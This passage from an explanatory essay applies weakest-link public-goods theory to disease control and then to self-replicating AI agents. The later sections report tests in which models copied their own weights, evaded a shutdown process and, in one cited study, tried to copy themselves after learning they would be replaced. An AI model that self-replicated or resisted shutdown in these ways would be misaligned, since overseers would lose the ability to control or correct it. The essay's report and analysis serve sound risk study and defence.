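Countries have no such court, and the rule would leave B 0.4 worse off, so B would not accept it voluntarily and would still need a payment. But Varian mentions another advantage of a standard, which does not depend on a court. When a standard is published, everybody knows which of the many equilibria to aim for, much as a known threshold helped the groups in Carlsson and colleagues' experiments.

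The main common standard for disease is the International Health Regulations. They oblige countries to notify WHO of outbreaks and to maintain core capacities in surveillance and response, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The current version, from 2005, gave countries until 2012 to develop these capacities. By 2014, only 64 countries had told WHO that they had done so. Another 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied.

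Those were the countries' own judgements. Governments still grade themselves every year, but since 2016 they can also invite a team of foreign and local experts to carry out a joint external evaluation, and over a hundred have done so. Comparisons have generally found that governments give themselves higher scores than the evaluation teams do. This is not always dishonest, since a ministry may count an untested plan, while the visiting experts ask to inspect facilities such as laboratories.

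An evaluation identifies what a country is missing, which helps donors decide what to pay for. Its main weakness is that the government must invite it, so a government with something to hide can avoid being evaluated. The commissions that certified smallpox eradication were much stricter, because no country could certify itself.

A country with high scores may also fail to use its capacities well. In 2019 the United States came first in the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of preparedness, but it then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

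### Losing access

A standard has more force if countries face consequences for falling short of it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It sends evaluators to check each country's laws and how well the country applies them. It puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list", with a plan and deadlines, and the worst on a "black list". FATF cannot impose fines, but its lists work because banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with the listed countries.

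Money laundering resembles a weakest-link problem, since criminals can move their money to wherever the rules are weakest. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. The exact figure is doubtful, because other studies have found smaller effects and listed countries usually have other problems that also deter investors.

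Countries' controls on money laundering have improved more clearly in law than in practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed by 2022 had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but far fewer applied them effectively. A parliament can pass a law in a month to satisfy evaluators, whereas training bank supervisors takes years.

Aviation safety is a more convincing case. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has checked whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. India failed in January 2014, its government approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors that month, and it regained its rating in April 2015. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, so the restriction does not always work quickly.

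Network operators also cut off careless hosting companies. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large networks of infected machines. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. It recovered within months as the criminals moved to other hosts, which suggests that cutting off one careless company does little if others will take its customers.

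Access penalties work only on countries that have access and want to keep it. North Korea has been on FATF's black list for years and has few legal financial connections left to lose. Penalties can also make matters worse when a country falls short because it is poor rather than careless, since lost trade leaves it with less money for the improvements that would end the penalty.

### Why countries hide outbreaks

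The American authorities penalise a country for poor aviation inspection, whether or not one of its aircraft has crashed. When a country reports a disease outbreak, however, other countries often impose trade and travel restrictions on it, even if its doctors did everything right. This is close to the strict liability that Varian advises against, and it gives governments a reason not to report outbreaks.

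Suppose a government that reports an outbreak loses 10 in trade and tourism. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that others find out anyway, in which case it loses 15 because they no longer trust it. The expected loss from silence is 4.5, so the government keeps quiet.

Other countries can make reporting cheaper than silence. Better surveillance could do this by raising the chance of discovery to 70%, which would bring the cost of silence to 10.5. Compensation of 6 would do it by cutting the net cost of reporting to 4. An agreement to limit trade losses to 4 would also work, if governments kept to it in a panic.

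Countries that report outbreaks can suffer economic losses. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports, causing estimated losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. China did not report the first SARS cases, from November 2002, to WHO until February 2003. After southern African scientists reported the Omicron variant, many countries banned flights from the region within days. Those governments were trying to protect themselves, but the variant had already spread elsewhere, and the bans may make the next government that finds a variant less willing to report it.

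The 2005 Regulations allow WHO to act on reports from the press, doctors and other unofficial sources and to ask the government concerned to confirm them, which raises the chance that an outbreak is discovered. They also oblige countries to justify restrictions that go further than WHO recommends. The use of unofficial reports has probably helped more. Emily Chan and colleagues estimated that the median time between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. Online news and expert networks grew quickly over the same years, so the Regulations explain only part of the improvement. The duty to justify restrictions has largely failed. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, dozens of countries restricted travel from West Africa against WHO's advice.

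Governments that report an outbreak may still withhold samples of the pathogen. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with WHO's laboratories. Its officials objected that foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on an exchange for influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Countries share samples, and manufacturers that use WHO's network help to pay for it and promise some of their vaccines in a pandemic. This gives countries a better incentive to share than a moral appeal would.

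### Treaties that wait for enough members

When countries hold back only because they doubt one another, a treaty that binds none of them until all have ratified it removes the doubt without payments or penalties, because no country loses anything by ratifying first. The ten countries would be in this position if elimination cost the tenth 4 instead of 8.

Such a clause could also help the group of five in which one country is far behind. Transfers failed there because each donor expected the others to continue without it. If the treaty lapsed when any member left, the level of defence would fall back to 20%, and a country with a cost of 6 would lose 2.4, far more than its 0.4 share of the payment. But members have to believe the treaty would lapse, and once one country had left, the other four would do better by carrying on.

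The number of countries that must join before a treaty takes effect also matters. In the tipping example, where protection cost five jurisdictions 15 each, two that started together made protection worthwhile for the other three. A treaty among those five should therefore take effect once two have joined. If it took effect with one, the first to join would pay 15 for protection worth 13.1. If it required all five, any one of them could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been held up in this way since 1996, because it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not.

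The participation clause of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals concerned. The protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 richer members paid developing members' extra costs of complying. Every country eventually joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Protecting the ozone layer is a summation good, meaning that it depends on countries' total effort rather than the weakest country's, so this success doesn't show that the same combination of measures could eradicate a disease.

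A treaty can attract enough members by requiring little of them. Arce and Sandler give the example of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels. On average, signatories had already made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty.

### The rules in December 2026

WHO's members have used two different ways of bringing new rules into force since COVID-19. On 1 June 2024, they adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations. These became binding on every country that did not object by 19 July 2025, including those that did nothing (South Centre, 2025). The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, binds only countries that ratify it and needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

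The amended Regulations came into force on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They define a new highest level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Health Policy Watch's *The world has won* lists other additions, including a national authority in each country to coordinate the work, a committee of member states to support it, and a mechanism to coordinate finance for developing countries. By Policy Circle's count, eleven of the 196 parties to the Regulations rejected the amendments and remain under the earlier rules.

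The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until countries finish its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, according to a May 2026 WHO announcement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The annex would extend the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them, with at least half of that share donated.

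Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In its latest announcement, on 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported progress and gave May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds of talks are due in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

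Much of the disagreement is about whether each side can rely on the other. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that richer countries wanted companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then share their data without being able to find out who had used it or claim vaccines in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and what a country must do after detecting one. Ramakrishnan works for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but he describes the talks as calm.

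The opt-out procedure has been faster. The amendments took less than 16 months from adoption to legal force, whereas the agreement had not opened for signature after 18 months. The procedure does not explain the whole difference, because the amendments also required less. A rule that binds governments by default can also bind some that have no intention of paying for what it requires.

The United States has moved away from both sets of rules. It rejected the amendments in July 2025 (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025), and its government says it formally left WHO on 22 January 2026, chiefly because of WHO's handling of COVID-19 (HHS, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). WHO (2026) replied that leaving makes the United States and the world less safe.

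Whether the United States has legally left WHO is disputed. WHO's constitution has no general provision for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it had paid its dues for the current year, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. RNZ (2026) reported in January that it had not paid for 2024 or 2025 and owed about $260 million. No American delegation attended the Assembly in May 2026, and *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the country lost its vote at the 2027 Assembly because of the unpaid dues. The Assembly thus treated it, in effect, as a member in arrears. Argentina has also announced its withdrawal, and the Assembly took note without further action, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support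 reforms of global health architecture*.

Losing a rich member harms some parts of the defence more than others. WHO can partly replace American money if other members pay more, just as eight countries could pay the tenth when one of the nine refused. Information is harder to replace, because nobody else can report an outbreak in Texas as early as American doctors can. The benefit-sharing system would also be worth less to poorer countries if the many large drug companies based in the United States stayed out of it.

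### Which remedy for which weakness

A country may have poor defences because it can't improve them, gains too little from doing so, doubts that others will do their part, or wants to hide a problem. These causes call for different responses.

| Cause of weakness | What is likely to help | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Staff, equipment and training, or cash if the country can buy what it needs | Penalties that leave it poorer |
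| Unwillingness | A payment that covers its loss, or the threat of losing access it values | Assurances that others will take part |
| Distrust of other countries | Inspection of everyone, and treaties that wait for enough members | A payment with no guarantee that others will act |
| Concealment | Outside surveillance, and compensation or benefits for sharing | Trade and travel bans after a report |

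It is hard to tell whether a government neglects disease control because it lacks the means or the will. A government that doesn't want to spend the money has an incentive to plead poverty, and a poor one can look indifferent. Offering help in kind is an inexpensive way to test which is true, because a government that lacks vaccinators will usually welcome them, while an unwilling one will find reasons to keep them away.

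Several causes of weakness can also occur together, or one can replace another. Ethiopia in the 1970s had few health workers, was at war and had other priorities. In Kano, the boycott of polio vaccine began with distrust of the countries that supplied it, and paying for more vaccinators would not have removed that distrust. The state resumed vaccination after its leaders approved supplies from Indonesia, which, like Kano, has a Muslim majority.

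Afghanistan is the hardest current case. Donors give the country the help it needs to pay for vaccination, but the Taliban's restrictions on house visits and female health workers limit what the money can achieve. Threats have little force against a government that most countries do not recognise and that has already lost much of its access to the international banking system. Offering to restore some of that access in return for house-to-house vaccination might work, but donors would be rewarding the Taliban for lifting their own ban.

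## Do replicating AI agents pose the same problem?

A replicating AI agent copies itself to other computers without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a full copy as one that includes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the program that directs the model and the software that both need to run. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without permission from the company that trained it.

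Such a spread could start with a criminal writing a worm that uses a language model to choose its attacks, or with somebody instructing an agent to copy itself. An agent could also copy itself without being told to, perhaps because it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off.

A worm can use a model without copying it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which a malicious instruction spread between AI applications. If a worm depends on a model that a company runs, the company can cut off its access, but a worm that carries its own copy of the weights has no supplier that could do this.

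Police can pursue people who release a worm or tell an agent to spread, but a model's developer is mainly responsible for making the model unlikely to copy itself without being told to. Once copies are spreading, stopping them takes much the same work however the spread began.

### What tests have shown

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems built on openly available models could copy themselves without human help. The models already had access to a computer, so they did not have to break into one or pay for one.

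The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided replication into obtaining resources, stealing model weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Black, Stickland and colleagues published its RepliBench tests of these abilities in 2025. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat but could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The institute said models were good at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the computers.

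The institute does not claim that a model that passes every component test can replicate from start to finish. If an agent had to complete four steps and managed each one 80% of the time, it would complete all four in only 41% of its attempts.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested the whole sequence in May 2026 on machines with deliberately weak security. Air and colleagues report that, excluding refusals, the share of attempts that produced a working copy of an openly available model rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6, and from 0% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers had told the models to replicate. Strong defences would stop most such attempts immediately, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate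 themselves*.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that carries its own AI model and generates a separate attack for each machine. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average, it spread to 20 of them within a week, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*.

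The copies repeated their attempts to break in, and 44% of single attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would break into 82% of machines and ten would break into almost all of them. But the worm missed more than a third of the network, so some machines could probably resist any number of attempts.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on much cheaper hosts, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. According to WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps needed to spread between such devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that a stronger model, GLM-5.2, spread another model to all eight devices on a test network in four of five attempts,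 though the researchers had first removed some of the protections. Anthropic expects small models to match this result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Outside experts disagree about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that he expects self-replicating models to appear. But he objects that Anthropic used an emulated network and a trivial flaw, and he thinks AI will mainly take over work people already do to build networks of hijacked machines. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates models, would have begun to worry about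 the summer of 2027.

There is less evidence about agents that copy themselves without being told to. Liu and colleagues asked agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Nobody told the agents to replicate. Seven of the 21 model versions tested moved the service, in at least some runs, to a separate installation that the process did not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs. The other 14 versions never did, although several kept adding copies where the process would remove them.

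The models in that experiment date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They were also instructed to provide uninterrupted service, and starting another copy is an ordinary way to do that, so the results are weak evidence that a model would try to escape its owner's control. Air and colleagues cite a more worrying 2024 study, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

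*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, still rates autonomous replication as speculative. It bases this on two conflicting studies from 2025, both from before the 2026 trials. Anthropic also said in October that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist, according to 24 Chasa, and nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside tests by then. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had caused unintended harm online, but an agent can break into a system without starting a copy of itself there.

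### Germs, worms and agents

The table compares replicating AI agents with the two older kinds of replicating threat.

| | Pathogens | Ordinary worms | Replicating AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hosts | People or animals without immunity | Machines with a particular flaw | Machines that can run the model and that the agent can rent or break into |
| Time to double | Usually days or weeks | Sometimes seconds | Probably days on household devices |
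| How the threat changes | Random mutation | Its author rewrites it | Copies can also change their own methods |
| What can restart it | Laboratory samples and animal hosts | Stored code | Stored weights |

The reproduction number (R) applies here too. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a population of agents can persist if new copies start faster than defenders take them down. Suppose each copy starts another every five days and lasts ten days before defenders remove it. R is then 2, and the population doubles about once a week. If defenders cut the average survival time to four days, R falls to 0.8 and the agents die out.

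AI agents would probably spread much more slowly than the fastest worms, because they have much more to copy. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even in compact form, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take 100 minutes to send it. The whole Slammer worm fitted into a 404-byte message. Moving gigabytes between household devices also creates unusual traffic that defenders can detect, as RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ навчився самостійно поширюватися* points out.

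Anthropic based its estimates on Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). If the number of copies doubled every four days, a single copy would become two million in 12 weeks. Defenders could therefore have weeks to respond, as they did with Conficker but not with Slammer.

Scarce hardware makes the weakest defender matter less. The largest models need expensive processors, most of which are in the data centres of a few companies and countries. Suppose four cloud providers with 95% of these processors check their customers and keep out intruders, while a fifth provider with the other 5% does neither. An agent can survive at the fifth provider, but it cannot occupy more than 5% of total capacity. The four careful providers have prevented most of the possible harm, even though they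 cannot eradicate the agent. Similarly, a country with few suitable processors can host few agents however poor its defences are, just as Monaco is too small to sustain measles.

An agent that rents computers has to pay for them. If each copy costs $1,500 a month to run and earns $1,000, the population shrinks as its money runs out, whereas a copy that earns $3,000 can pay for a second one. In its 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to very large populations of such agents, provided they could earn enough, for example through online fraud.

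Hardware is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2024. The Toronto worm needs only one graphics processor, which belongs to a victim, so extra copies cost the attacker nothing. Anthropic ran a model on 15 linked TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Household devices are in every country and often get security updates less frequently than phones and laptops, according to The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?*. If models that run on household devices become good enough to replicate, careful cloud providers will protect the world much less.

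Over the same period, two leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic first made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model.

Publishing model weights follows the weakest-link rule closely. If ten developers have equally capable models and only one publishes its weights, anyone who wants to build a replicating agent can use that model. Commercial safeguards such as refusals and usage limits do not stop somebody who runs an open model on their own computer, and nobody can recall a file after thousands of people have downloaded it. But far fewer organisations can train a leading model than there are countries, so an agreement would need fewer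 members.

AI agents' ability to adapt on purpose also makes weak defences more dangerous. Pathogens adapt through random mutation, and Conficker changed only when its author rewrote it. In Anthropic's tests, new copies of an agent that received records of their predecessors' work succeeded in 61% to 84% of cases, compared with 45% without the records. A population of agents in one badly defended country could therefore learn methods that work in better defended ones.

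Adaptation also removes some of the protection that comes from variety among machines. Suppose each vulnerable machine has one of 20 equally common flaws. An ordinary worm that exploits one flaw can infect 5% of those machines, while an agent that can exploit any of the 20 can infect them all. If the two are otherwise alike and the worm has an R0 of 2, the agent's R0 is 40, and critical coverage rises from 50% to 97.5%.

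Eradicating replicating AI agents looks even harder than eradicating a disease. Defenders would have to find every running copy in every country, and anyone with the stored weights could then start again. Anthropic advises people to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". A surviving population would also threaten well-defended jurisdictions if it learned to get past their defences, and AI agents seem especially likely to learn this.

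### Harden every target or control the source?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for decentralised defence in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, better air filtering against disease, and software proven to lack certain flaws. People and organisations can adopt many of these separately, so nobody needs the power to decide who may develop AI, a power Buterin considers dangerous in itself.

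Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies could be too dangerous for this approach. He imagines physicists discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a large enough population, somebody would use such a bomb, and cities could not protect themselves. The world would have to keep the method from spreading or watch people closely enough to stop them in time. He recognises that such surveillance could help a tyrant.

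The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a single copy can do. If an agent is dangerous mainly in large numbers, defenders can accept a few surviving copies and only need to keep R below one. If one copy could cause a catastrophe, even a small R would be too high, and Bostrom's argument would apply. Today's small models look much more like the first kind of threat.

Hardening targets alone may not stop an agent from spreading. Suppose an agent has an R0 of 4. If owners secure 60% of the possible hosts, R falls to 1.6 and the agent still spreads. If internet providers also find and disconnect infected machines twice as fast, R falls to 0.8. AI can help with both tasks, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, though someone still has to install the patches.

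The owners of infected machines often have little reason to clean them up. A TV box may still play films while it runs part of somebody else's model, so its owner may neither notice nor care. The effort to clean up Conficker failed for much the same reason. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic says defence will need manufacturers and internet providers to work together. That is more centralised than leaving security to each owner, but far short of the global surveillance Bostrom describes.

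Control at the source is weak in a different way, because it has to reach every source. It is most practical while only a few companies can train a dangerous model, and becomes harder as training gets cheaper. It also comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Hardening therefore seems the better defence against today's open models, but control at the source could still matter for more capable models that nobody has published yet.

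Buterin leaves room for some central control. In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, he suggested that if weaker measures such as liability rules were not enough, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Such a cut would slow careful developers as well as careless ones, but nobody would have to tell them apart.

### AI safety as a public good

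*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how well the theory of public goods fits AI, and suggests that different parts of AI safety follow different aggregation rules. Common standards for safety tests depend on many countries' combined effort. A new way of proving that a system is reliable could come from one laboratory and serve everybody. Basic safety and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger people everywhere.

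Developers can disrupt this division by moving to countries with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Strict rules in nine countries may achieve little if the tenth accepts the developers who leave. Sharing discoveries is also harder than it was with vaccines. Research that makes a model safer often also makes it more capable, so a government may keep the results from its rivals.

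The weak links are also in different places. The last countries with smallpox were poor, and outside money and staff helped them eliminate it. Blomquist and colleagues think most risks from AI may originate in a handful of countries, which already have money and experts. Training and equipment would do little to stop a rich developer from skipping safety tests to save time. Calling AI safety everybody's responsibility could even help the leading developers and their governments avoid theirs.

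Competition also changes the incentives. Suppose two developers play an assurance game in which each earns 4 from its models, careful testing costs each 1, and each loses 2 from accidents if either is careless. Each nets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it nets 2 and the careful one nets 1.

Now suppose that a careless developer releases its model first and takes sales worth 3 from a careful rival. It nets 5 while the rival loses 2, so each does better by being careless whatever the other does. Both end up with 2, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoners' dilemma, even though safety still depends on the less careful of the two. Hirshleifer's hopeful result for weakest-link goods assumes that nobody profits from being the weakest link, but a developer might in a race to release the best model.

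### The agreements of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It could reassure the signatories about one another if the auditors are strict, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

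The least careful developer can stay out of the accord. No Chinese company signed it, so it places no duties on Zhipu AI, for example, whose GLM-5.2 completed the whole replication sequence in Anthropic's simplified tests. The accord also does not cover most hosts. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the world's largest cloud services, were not among the six signatories.

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so the dialogue between the two includes the right countries. On 25 September, the American government announced that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. A warning through that channel could give the other country days to prepare, which would be useful against an agent whose copies double in number over days. But a government may hesitate to report an accident that embarrasses its companies, just as governments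 hesitate to report disease outbreaks. Neither country has promised to hold its developers to a common standard.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its AI Act mentions self-copying models among the risks it is meant to address, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers also cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so they work like the access penalties in aviation. A developer that does not need European customers has less to lose, and withdrawing a model does not delete copies of its weights.

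The Act could also miss the small models that might spread between household devices. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion fragments, would need about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

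None of these three arrangements makes the owners of poorly defended computers improve them. Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer. From December 2027, it is due to require manufacturers that sell connected devices in the EU to build in basic security and fix flaws for a set period, usually at least five years. It could also improve devices elsewhere if manufacturers sell the same models worldwide. But most devices sold before that date are exempt, and some, such as cheap TV boxes, can stay in use for years.
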